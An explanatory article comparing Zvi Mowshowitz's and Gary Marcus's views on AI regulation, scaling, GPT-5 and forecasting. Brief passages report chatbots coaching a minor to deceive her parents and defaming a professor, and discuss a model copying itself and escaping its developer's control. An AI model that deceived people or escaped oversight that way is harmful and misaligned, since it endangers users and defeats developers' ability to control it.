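# Zvi Mowshowitz and Gary Marcus on AI capabilities and regulation

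## Who the two writers are and where they agree on regulation

Gary Marcus and Zvi Mowshowitz are American writers on artificial intelligence. Both want governments to regulate it, but they disagree sharply about how capable it is. Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who has argued for more than two decades that the dominant kind of AI is unreliable. Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter and thinks advanced AI may kill everyone. He quotes and comments on Marcus's public statements more often than Marcus comments on his.

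Their dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training adjusts billions of an LLM's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions of text. Companies have improved LLMs largely by scaling, which means using more parameters, data and computing power. Some use the term narrowly, for making the model bigger, while the broad sense also includes using more computation while the model answers. The two men disagree mainly about whether scaling leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable and flexible as a human expert across fields.

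Marcus's doubts are older than LLMs. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that the neural networks of the day did well on cases resembling their training examples and badly on others. In one demonstration, a network was trained on a very simple rule, copying its input. The training examples were all even binary numbers, so the last digit was always 0. Given an odd number, the network copied the earlier digits but still put 0 at the end. Nothing it had learned about the other digits carried over to the last one. Marcus concluded that minds also need explicit rules and symbols. In a passage reprinted by Mind Matters (2025), he recalled starting his newsletter in May 2022 on the claim that scaling LLMs would not bring AGI. He made the case again in the New York Times in 2025.

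Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, publishes on Substack as thezvi. He sorts the week's AI news under recurring headings, such as "The Quest for Sane Regulations", in numbered issues. He quotes people by name and adds his own judgement, in anything from one line to several paragraphs.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The other witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM. The exchanges below come from *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the session. Marcus told the senators that he had mostly stopped writing about technical questions that February and turned to policy. He made the change because of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had advised a journalist to get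 a divorce. Microsoft kept Sydney on the market, but Marcus would have withdrawn it for a while.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Marcus named a safety review before wide deployment, a monitoring agency with the power to recall products, and funding for safety research. At other points he also called for an international body. Four weeks later he added details in written answers, Marcus (2023), *Replies to Senate Queries*.

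He modelled the review on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale in the United States. A company that wanted to release a system to, say, a hundred million people would have to submit a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms. Outside scientists would examine it and could demand more data or safeguards. Whether a system needed review would depend on the size of its audience, however powerful the model was, and small research deployments would need little more than registration.

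Marcus mostly had in mind harms that chatbots had already caused. One chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another had coached a user who claimed to be 13 on how to deceive her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. He also worried about AutoGPT, open-source software that let a language model write code and use the internet with little supervision, and he wanted an external agency to check such products for security risks before release. AutoGPT is a slightly awkward example because outside developers built it within weeks of OpenAI's releasing plug-ins for ChatGPT, and a review that depends on audience size could easily have missed it.

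The agency would take over once a product was released. Marcus told Senator Dick Durbin that existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission could handle parts of the problem, but that there were too many risks and the field moved too fast to rely on them alone, so he wanted a cabinet-level organisation. It would audit deployed systems for bias and medical misinformation, look for gaps in existing law, and withdraw products that proved dangerous, as he thought Microsoft should have done with Sydney. Marcus also wanted generative systems to carry licences and watermarks so that people could trace harm, such as mass-produced misinformation or automated cybercrime, to the company whose tool had caused it.

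For international coordination, he suggested an AI safety organization similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and a global agency to align national policies. Part of his argument was commercial, since models are expensive to train and no company wants to train 190 versions to satisfy 190 countries. He had little to offer on how governments would reach an agreement, and told Durbin that the diplomacy was over his pay grade.

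Marcus's research proposal draws on his technical views. To make a chatbot refuse harmful requests, companies collect examples of harmful content, label them, and train the model to react to similar cases. Marcus told Senator Mazie Hirono that this approach is too narrow because nobody knows how to build a system that understands harm in general. He therefore wanted public money for AI that could reason about human values, and he thought generative AI was a poor foundation for it. His objection applies the argument of *The Algebraic Mind* to safety. If networks generalise badly from examples, a model that learned safety from examples will be unsafe in unfamiliar situations.

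### Mowshowitz's account of the hearing

Mowshowitz covered the hearing the same week in *AI #12*. He gave Altman several paragraphs and briefly rebuked Montgomery because IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI but none for the training of models. His only assessment of Marcus was that he "was an excellent Gary Marcus", which sounds like praise for a familiar performance and gives no opinion on FDA-style review or a recall power.

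Mowshowitz also credited Altman with the only clear and crisp answer on what regulations to adopt, but the transcript shows that Marcus had answered the same question from Kennedy moments earlier, with three numbered proposals. Mowshowitz's claim that Altman's answer was the strongest in content is better supported. Kennedy had asked the witnesses to assume that some people in AI might use it to kill everyone, deliberately or not. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits, and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Nothing on Marcus's list addressed that scenario as directly.

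Mowshowitz was right that Marcus echoed Altman's warning about small developers. Asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman said that heavy rules might crush start-ups and open-source projects. Marcus agreed with all of this and added the risk of regulatory capture, where an industry controls its regulator. He feared rules that would do little except impose costs only the biggest companies could bear.

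Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When Marcus's turn came, he said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal went back to Altman, who spoke of "significant harm to the world" but still did not mention extinction.

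In his own account, Mowshowitz put that second answer directly after Blumenthal's question and left Marcus out. Marcus had pressed the point Mowshowitz cared about most, but a reader of *AI #12* could learn this only from posts that Mowshowitz quoted from other people, one of whom wrote that Marcus had "asked again".

Mowshowitz's harshest line was that the opening statements made it clear that nobody involved cared about existential risk or was likely even aware of it. Existential risk here means the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future from humans. His criticism is fair as a description of what people said. Blumenthal listed dangers ranging from disinformation and fraud to mass unemployment, which he called perhaps the biggest nightmare. Senator Josh Hawley compared AI to the atom bomb but did not talk about extinction. Altman spoke of "serious risks" and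 of licences for models above some level of capability. Montgomery told the senators that the systems were within human control. Marcus warned about elections, false evidence in court, bad medical advice and a chatbot that seemed to have played a role in a suicide.

It is wrong as a claim about what these people knew or cared about. Altman had written the sentence that Blumenthal read out, and Mowshowitz himself concluded later in the same issue that Altman had made a strategic decision not to mention that everyone might die. Marcus had signed the open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Later in the hearing, he raised the prospect of machines that improve themselves and said the session had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks".

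### Two different reasons for regulating

Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #12* that he would oppose AI regulation if he saw no chance of AI killing everybody or seizing control of the future. He thinks most regulation of most technologies is foolish but treats AI as an exception. He also said he was growing more optimistic about the good that LLMs could do on misinformation, the first danger Marcus described to the Senate.

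Marcus's case for regulation would hold even if the risk of extinction were zero. He summed it up for the senators as a "perfect storm" of corporate irresponsibility, widespread deployment, inadequate regulation and unreliable systems. More than three years later, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he happened "not to worry too much about extinction", because humans are resilient and spread widely over the earth.

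Both men's arguments support some of the same rules. The best documented is outside testing before release, which Marcus asked for at the hearing. Mowshowitz, commenting on a survey of experts, called the practices they favoured "strong concrete starting points", though not sufficient. Those practices included risk assessments before deployment and third-party audits. Both men could also accept some labelling of AI output. Marcus wanted watermarks, and Mowshowitz said that marking AI-generated audio and images, one of several proposals from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, seemed fine. He said the same about making companies disclose data to researchers and officials. Neither measure does much about extinction, so Mowshowitz probably overstated his position a little when he said he would oppose regulation if not for that risk.

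Of the two, only Marcus supports copyright rules. He told the senators that developers should use copyrighted work only if its owner opts in, and that after perhaps three years, any system that can't identify its sources should not be allowed to use such work at all. Mowshowitz was impatient with the underlying complaint, and pointed out in *AI #12* that every writer and artist has copyrighted work in their own "training data".

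Limits on training divide them the other way, and this difference has the largest consequences. The practices Mowshowitz called a good start included pausing the training of dangerous models. Marcus signed the pause letter but told Hawley that he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and that the focus should be on a moratorium on deployment, with research continuing. A check before release comes in time if the danger is false medical advice reaching millions of people. It may come too late if the danger is a model that can escape its developer's control, since that could happen inside the company before it applies to release the model.

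### State laws, model approval and a pause, 2024 to 2026

Mowshowitz and Marcus agree most clearly in opposing a federal attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 a House committee added a clause to a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing any law regulating AI for ten years. Mowshowitz called it "completely insane" in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. The same month, Marcus and Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester attacked it in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025).

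Their reasons overlap a good deal. Both pieces object that Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the state ones, and both mention deepfakes, the fabricated images and recordings that many states had begun to restrict. Their other reasons reflect their usual concerns. Hester and Marcus also listed discriminatory lending, unsafe self-driving vehicles and invasive surveillance at work, while Mowshowitz wanted states to stay free to pass laws against catastrophic risk. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. When the White House took up the idea again that autumn, Marcus (2025), in *Mayday the White House is attempting to circumvent Congress*, repeated that a moratorium on state laws was a terrible idea.

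The state law Mowshowitz had in mind was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill would mainly have required any developer spending $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol. In 2025 he counted its requirements, including reasonable care against catastrophic harm, among the kinds of things "we need" states to do. Hester and Marcus touched on the subject once, noting that the federal clause would block laws making AI companies liable for catastrophic damage, "as the California Assembly tried to do". This defends California's right to legislate without endorsing the bill.

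A year later Marcus co-wrote *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test* (Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques, 2026), which is noticeably warier of new law and proposes a three-stage test for bills. A legislator should first replace "AI" with "software" in a bill and ask whether existing law already covers the harm. If it does, guidance from an attorney general is enough. If it doesn't, the legislator weighs the bill's effects on harm, national security, innovation and market concentration. Finally, the legislator asks whether the rule binds whoever can prevent the harm, whether the harm would happen anyway through unregulated substitutes, whether the rule can adapt, and whether the responsible agency can enforce it.

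They thought that broad federal preemption of state law failed this test, and that mandatory approval of frontier models, the most advanced systems, also failed it in the form then under discussion in Washington. Sonnenfeld and colleagues gave three reasons for opposing mandatory approval: most harms arise in deployment rather than in the decision to release a model, open-source models would escape the rule, and no federal agency had the expertise to run it. They would accept a narrower check on whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they spoke well of voluntary testing agreements between the government and the labs.

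The article also notes that Marcus had proposed FDA-like vetting to the Senate in 2023, which is in tension with the article's own position. The first objection mostly doesn't apply to his proposal, since he had always tied the review to mass deployment, but the other two apply to it as much as to anyone else's. Marcus may have changed his mind, or he and his two co-authors may have settled on a position all three could sign. He still wanted a regulator. In September 2026 he wrote that the country "certainly" needs an AI agency, and in October *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his view that self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient.

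The article also shows that the two arguments for regulation can lead to different rules for frontier models. Sonnenfeld and colleagues criticized SB 53, the transparency law California enacted, and New York's similar RAISE Act for placing duties on developers, arguing that the catastrophic harms in question arise mainly in deployment. Anyone who shares Mowshowitz's premise would place those duties on developers. He valued SB 1047's requirement that a company tell the state it was training a frontier model and how it planned to do so safely.

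Proposals to slow development itself became prominent in the second half of 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July for tools to slow AI if necessary. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced development and ban superintelligent AI. Marcus (2026) opposed the bill the same day in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He wrote that a permanent ban by one country went too far, but that a temporary pause might be needed, perhaps for years, until people had much better ideas about regulation and about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as humans intend. His openness to a pause went further than his position in 2023, when he wanted to hold back deployment but let research continue.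 Mowshowitz had returned to the arguments about pausing that spring in a section of *AI #162*, but he wrote it before the letter and the bill, so it isn't evidence that he agreed with Marcus on either.

Six days after opposing the ban, Marcus called for a public boycott of generative AI. Among other evidence, he cited a post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within a decade and said there was not yet a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Marcus thinks that fear is overdone, but he objected that the labs shared it and were going ahead anyway, without the public's consent.

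## Failed prompts as evidence: the dispute over GPT-5 and scaling

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Two days later, in a newsletter post, *GPT-5* (2025), Marcus wrote that users had found "the usual ridiculous errors" within hours. The model still broke the rules of chess and muddled parts and wholes in pictures. Some of its defenders pointed out that an older model was generating the pictures, but Marcus thought this a poor excuse for a product that was supposed to be close to AGI. His own hour with GPT-5 went better than the post's tone suggests. It got several of his first questions right and did badly only when he turned to images, and he conceded that it was "not a terrible model".

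A few weeks later Marcus made the case in a New York Times essay. He wrote that GPT-5 had failed some simple maths questions, couldn't count reliably and sometimes gave absurd answers to old riddles. It still hallucinated, presenting invented things as fact, though less often than earlier models. He called it a step forward, but concluded that it "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam" and that governments and investors had to rethink plans built on inflated expectations.

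Marcus gives these errors so much weight because he traces them all to the weakness he described in *The Algebraic Mind*, poor generalisation beyond the training data. He found fresh support in an Arizona State University study whose abstract described step-by-step reasoning in LLMs as "a brittle mirage" outside the range of their training data. If he is right, a company can fix any particular mistake without fixing the weakness that caused it.

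### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz went through the essay that September and found much of it highly misleading for a typical Times reader. He wrote that its evidence on counting was a single adversarial example, a question built or selected to make a model fail. Anyone who asked GPT-5 to count something for a practical purpose, he argued, would get the right number.

Mowshowitz made a similar objection about the riddles. He said GPT-5 would "nail" a real old riddle, and that the ones it missed were imitations that resembled a famous riddle but had a different answer. For example, in one famous riddle a boy's father dies in a crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is "my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. An imitation could state at the outset that the surgeon is the boy's father. A model that still answers "his mother" has answered the old riddle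 instead of the new one. Mowshowitz asked why anyone should care, since nobody meets such riddles in practice.

Mowshowitz also objected that Marcus had judged the wrong versions of GPT-5. The name covered several models, and an automatic router chose which one answered. Mowshowitz said the reported failures came from GPT-5-Auto or the base version, and that a test of scaling should use GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-Pro, which spend more computation on each answer. The mistakes are fair evidence about the product, since people who used the router got them whatever GPT-5-Pro could have done, but they are poor evidence about the limits of the technology. Marcus's earlier evidence was open to the same objection. Early in 2025 he published errors that the free version of ChatGPT had made in a table of US states, and another user put the same questions to o1, a paid model, and got none of those errors.

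Two of the essay's points had little to do with GPT-5's ability. Many users had asked for the old model back, but Mowshowitz said they missed its personality. When Marcus called GPT-5 bad news for investors, Mowshowitz answered that AI stocks were still rising, which is mainly evidence of what investors believed.

Mowshowitz was less convincing about hype. Marcus's essay said Sam Altman had implied that GPT-5 could be tantamount to AGI, and Mowshowitz objected that Altman never claimed it would be. That is true, but "implied" seems fair, because the essay defined AGI as AI as smart and flexible as any human expert, and at the launch Altman compared using GPT-5 to talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

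Mowshowitz conceded that OpenAI had botched the launch and that GPT-5 was not fully reliable. He also considered it only an incremental improvement on o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model (an LLM trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers). He credited Marcus for acknowledging a step forward, and he liked the essay's reminder that the "laws" of scaling are extrapolations from past trends.

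### Typical and adversarial questions

Mowshowitz's individual objections rest on a general test. He wants people to treat a failed prompt like any other experiment and ask whether the tester tried to make the model fail or set it up to succeed, whether the question was typical or adversarial, and whether the failure came on the first try or the tester went looking for it. Saying that a model "can't" do something is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the model never does it, doesn't do it without help, doesn't do it reliably or doesn't do it perfectly.

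Marcus wrote in the Times that GPT-5 "couldn't count reliably", not that it could never count. But a model's reliability depends on how often it gets the right answer, and a few examples can't establish that. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Mowshowitz quoted, agreed that one could get bad answers to basic maths questions out of GPT-5, but said that reporting it this way was likely to mislead readers about what such models could do.

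Suppose, for example, that a model correctly answers 98 of 100 counting questions sampled from what people actually ask, but only 2 of 10 that a critic chose to make it fail.

Getting 98 correct answers out of 100 gives an estimate of what users will experience, and the true rate probably lies somewhere between 93% and 99%. This result refutes "can't count", if that means "never counts correctly", as well as "counts perfectly". Whether 98% is reliable enough depends on the job. If the errors are random, someone who needs fifty correct answers in a row has only about a 36% chance of getting them.

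The score of 2 out of 10 doesn't indicate how well the model does in ordinary use, because the critic picked the questions for their difficulty. A critic who discarded 200 questions that the model got right while looking for these ten would report the same score. The score does show that the model's way of counting, whatever it is, fails under conditions that somebody can find. Pooling the two sets gives 100 out of 110, or 91%, but this number is meaningless because it depends on how many trick questions the critic wrote.

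Marcus's best reply is that someone who understands counting doesn't fall from 98% to 20% because a question is oddly worded. The drop suggests that the model has learned methods that work on familiar questions without learning the general rule. This would also answer Mowshowitz's question about why anyone should care about altered riddles. A rare disease can look like a common one, and a model that jumps to the familiar answer will be wrong when accuracy matters most. But doubting that a model has general understanding is different from saying it "couldn't count", which is the impression Times readers were left with.

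The reply also fails to distinguish unfamiliar questions from questions chosen because models fail on them. An unfamiliar question need not have been chosen for that reason, and models get doctored riddles wrong because the riddles look familiar. To show that LLMs fail on unfamiliar problems in general, a tester would have to choose the questions in advance and make them harder by a fixed rule. Researchers at Apple had done roughly that two months before GPT-5 came out.

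### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and four co-authors gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Adding discs leaves the rules unchanged and only lengthens the solution. With N discs the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves, 7 discs need 127 and 8 discs need 255.

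*The Illusion of Thinking* compared reasoning models with standard counterparts, such as Claude with and without its thinking mode. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero for both kinds on large ones. The paper concluded that reasoning models fail to use explicit algorithms and reason inconsistently from one puzzle to another.

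Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* Claude solved the 7-disc Tower of Hanoi less than 80% of the time and the 8-disc version almost never, although a bright, patient seven-year-old can learn the game and Herbert Simon had solved it with AI in 1957. Mirzadeh told him that the models did no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm to follow. Marcus admitted that many people also fail with 8 discs, but he replied that people invented computers to do such things without error and that he had no interest in an AGI that couldn't do arithmetic.

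Mowshowitz responded to the paper the same month in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, which does not mention Marcus. He did not dispute the experiments, but he blamed the abstract for the misleading story that the press picked up. The researchers had required the models to write out every move, and readers took failure to do so as inability to reason. He argued that a model that doesn't do something may still be able to do it, that it may lack the room to write out a full answer, and that more adversarial examples prove less.

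The models did lack room to write out solutions for the tallest towers. LLMs write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a maximum output. A user whom Mowshowitz quoted reran the puzzle and found that each move took about 10 tokens. A 14-disc solution therefore needs about 164,000 tokens, and the highest limit among the models he listed was 128,000, so a score of zero was guaranteed. But Marcus pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that this can't explain failure at 8 discs, where the 255 moves fit easily.

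Occasional slips can't explain Claude's failure at 8 discs either. If Claude had the same small chance of error on every move and solved 7 discs 80% of the time, it should solve 8 discs about 64% of the time, because the solution is twice as long and 0.8 squared is 0.64. Marcus reported a rate near zero, so something else must change at about that size. The user who reran the puzzle saw a possible cause. Above roughly 7 discs, Claude stopped working through the moves, stated the algorithm and wrote out an answer without checking individual steps. That looks more like not attempting the work than being unable to do it, which favours Mowshowitz. But anyone who needs the answer still doesn't get it, and Mowshowitz did not explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference.

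Several critics noted that the models could solve the puzzles by writing a program. Marcus accepted this in some cases and claimed it as "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", his preferred approach, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. The claim is reasonable, since program code is symbolic. But if an LLM that runs code counts as neurosymbolic, then the companies he criticises were already building what he recommends, and their later successes can't count simply as defeats for his view or as victories for pure LLMs.

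The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post on *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, considered the whole argument irrelevant because reasoning models were useful to him whether or not they could solve the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus replied that he could accept that the models were somewhat useful and still dispute claims that AGI was imminent.

Marcus faced a harder result in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An essay in Quanta Magazine described "intellectual whiplash" at this coming so soon after the Apple paper. Olympiad problems are new each year and aren't chosen to expose or hide the weaknesses of LLMs, so success on them is good evidence that reasoning models can handle some unfamiliar problems. The models may still lose track of a long mechanical procedure, which is what the Apple researchers measured.

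### The quarrel over whether GPT-5 was scaled up

Even a long list of genuine errors would show diminishing returns from scaling only if OpenAI had scaled GPT-5 up and seen little improvement. The journalist Shakeel Hashim complained on Twitter that the Times essay never mentioned that GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model.

Marcus called this intellectually dishonest. He wrote that GPT-5 was at least as big as GPT-4.5, which was much bigger than GPT-4, the model he had used for comparison. Hashim answered that GPT-5 was certainly not ten times the scale of GPT-4 and that plenty of evidence suggested it was smaller than GPT-4.5. Marcus then softened his claim, saying the two might be the same size, and noted that OpenAI had said little. He added that if OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-5, that was even more reason to think the company knew scaling had reached diminishing returns. Another user observed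 that OpenAI had struggled to serve GPT-4.5 and charged far more for it. Marcus asked what it implied about scaling if a company valued at $300 billion couldn't afford to continue.

Mowshowitz sided with Hashim, whose statement he called "flat out true". He thought it very obvious that GPT-4.5 was the bigger model, and that OpenAI had decided it was more economical to serve a smaller model to more people and let it reason for longer. He conceded that making models bigger had "lost steam" relative to other methods because of the cost, but said this was already clear from o1, o3 and GPT-4.5.

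Mowshowitz and Hashim have the stronger argument about GPT-5's size, although they were inferring it from prices and speed because OpenAI had not published the number of parameters. Marcus's second argument is more interesting, because a company that stops enlarging its models presumably expects a poor return from making them larger, which is some evidence for diminishing returns. But Marcus drew the same conclusion whether or not GPT-5 was bigger, so GPT-5 could hardly have shown it "decisively".

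Much of the quarrel comes from using "scaling" in two senses. The narrow sense is making a model bigger, and the broad sense also includes having it do more computation before it answers. GPT-5-Thinking was scaled up in the broad sense, even if GPT-5 was small, because it could generate thousands more tokens of reasoning before answering. Marcus's essay attacked a strategy of "merely making A.I. bigger", and Mowshowitz replied that this was not the companies' strategy.

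### Pretraining since GPT-5

Companies train an LLM in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, rewards good answers and teaches the model to reason. Fifteen months after GPT-5, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed it as a common measure of progress. The figures bear directly on the narrow question.

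The measure is log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging the results. Lower is better. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Reasoning before answering doesn't lower the score, so the score reflects only what the model learned in pretraining.

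Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data covered 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI's pretraining progress was very slow when Marcus wrote his essay, which supports his case. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 was barely ahead of GPT-4 in pretraining, although nearly three years separated them. He said that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

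AI capabilities had continued to improve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Progress also continued after GPT-5, which the research group Epoch AI scored at 150.0 on its index. GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven months later, scored 158.6.

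The fast period began only six months after GPT-5, which counts against any claim that pretraining had run out. Its cause is less certain. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the flat stretch reflected one company's difficulties, and the steep one is partly catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI's test sample was small. Kaplan (2026), at Anthropic, published a curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that also falls over time, so the improvement is at least not peculiar to OpenAI.

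None of these curves shows how much of the improvement came from making models bigger. Better data and more efficient training also lower the loss, and Raschka wanted to see the same chart plotted against the computation used. The 2026 data therefore do not refute Marcus's more careful claim that pure scaling will not lead to AGI. A study of models whose parameters are public may even support it slightly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) estimated that when these models were compared at equal perplexity, they still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov does not assume, a large part of recent progress came from something other than better pretraining.

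## Forecasts and bets: how Marcus's record stands up

Marcus's public doubts about scaling go back to March 2022, when *Nautilus* magazine published his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, so it includes LLMs. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3, the best-known LLM at the time, a story about a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead."

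The essay's claim is more cautious than its title. Marcus wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". His evidence was that models even larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He expected neurosymbolic AI to do better, and wrote that he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years. He gave no date or test, so nobody can score the essay like a bet.

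In his September 2025 critique of Marcus's Times essay, Mowshowitz judged Marcus's "wall" claim by asking readers to compare GPT-5 with what they had in 2022 and "tell me we 'hit a wall.'" He also quoted a joke that Marcus had accurately predicted AI would reach gold at the Mathematical Olympiad "and then hit a wall (upcoming)".

This is hard to rebut as a reply to the title. Reasoning was one of the four areas where Marcus saw scaling falter, and later models were enormously better at it. Much of the gain came from reasoning models instead of bigger ones, but that doesn't help Marcus, because reasoning models are still deep learning.

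Marcus has since described the essay more narrowly. He told Communications of the ACM that it "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI", a claim that is still unsettled. The essay itself contains fairly little about AGI and a lot about whether anyone can trust these systems when a mistake would have serious consequences. His case is stronger on that question. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns" again, and GPT-5 still hallucinated. Models improved a great deal between 2022 and 2025, but that doesn't show that the later ones are reliable enough for medicine or driving.

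### Seven predictions for 2024

On 10 March 2024, Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. When the year ended, he reviewed them in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* and judged all seven "pretty much right on the money". He added that o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not released, might warrant a caveat.

He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, to criticise this scorecard. Habryka took each prediction, wrote down its opposite, and asked which of the two fitted 2024 better. His marks came to 3.25 out of 7. (A "moat" is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy.)

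| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's mark | Habryka's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20, from over 10 companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Competition on price was aggressive |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 | Ambiguous, since the leading companies stayed the same |
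| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest of any technology in US history |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia made enormous profits, and few companies shared them |

Marcus called this uncharitable and biased. He conceded that 7 to 10 was an underestimate, but said that only about two such models existed when he made the prediction and that people were surprised he expected so many. He was most annoyed at getting no credit on GPT-5, which he said practically everybody had thought was imminent.

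He has a point about GPT-5. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of its release before January 2025 at 76%. Marcus predicted otherwise and was right. But he also predicted "no massive advance", and o1 and o3 made large gains on hard science, maths and programming questions. Half a mark seems fairer than 0 or 1.

Habryka's mark for profits also looks too harsh. "Split 7 to 10 ways" presumably refers to the companies making the 7 to 10 models, which would leave out a chip maker like Nvidia, and most of those companies were losing money. On adoption, Habryka counted companies that were trying to use AI, while Marcus objected that a trial is not lasting adoption. Nobody could have known by December 2024 which trials would last. Half a mark for adoption and most of a mark for profits, along with the half for GPT-5, would bring the total to about 5. Habryka thought 4 was defensible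 and 5 a serious stretch. A total of 7 is hard to reach without reading every ambiguity in Marcus's favour.

Marcus was more critical of his other forecasts in the same review. He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, let alone one valuing it at over $150 billion, and wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had overstated his prediction that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment. AI-generated misinformation had spread as he warned in 2022, but had done less damage than he feared.

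### The offers to Musk and the bet with Brundage

Marcus has also tried to get optimists to bet on their forecasts. In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Wadhwa and Marcus reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022) that other backers had raised the stake to $500,000 within days and that Musk had not replied.

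Marcus and Davis had drawn up five tests for this offer: understanding films, understanding novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing long programs without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Passing any three would count as AGI.

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus replied with an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, after an investor offered to raise the stake to that amount. Musk didn't take this bet either, and he would probably have lost. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of such forecasts, rated Musk's prediction mostly false, but noted that it was hard to evaluate because AI is very good at some things and bad at others.

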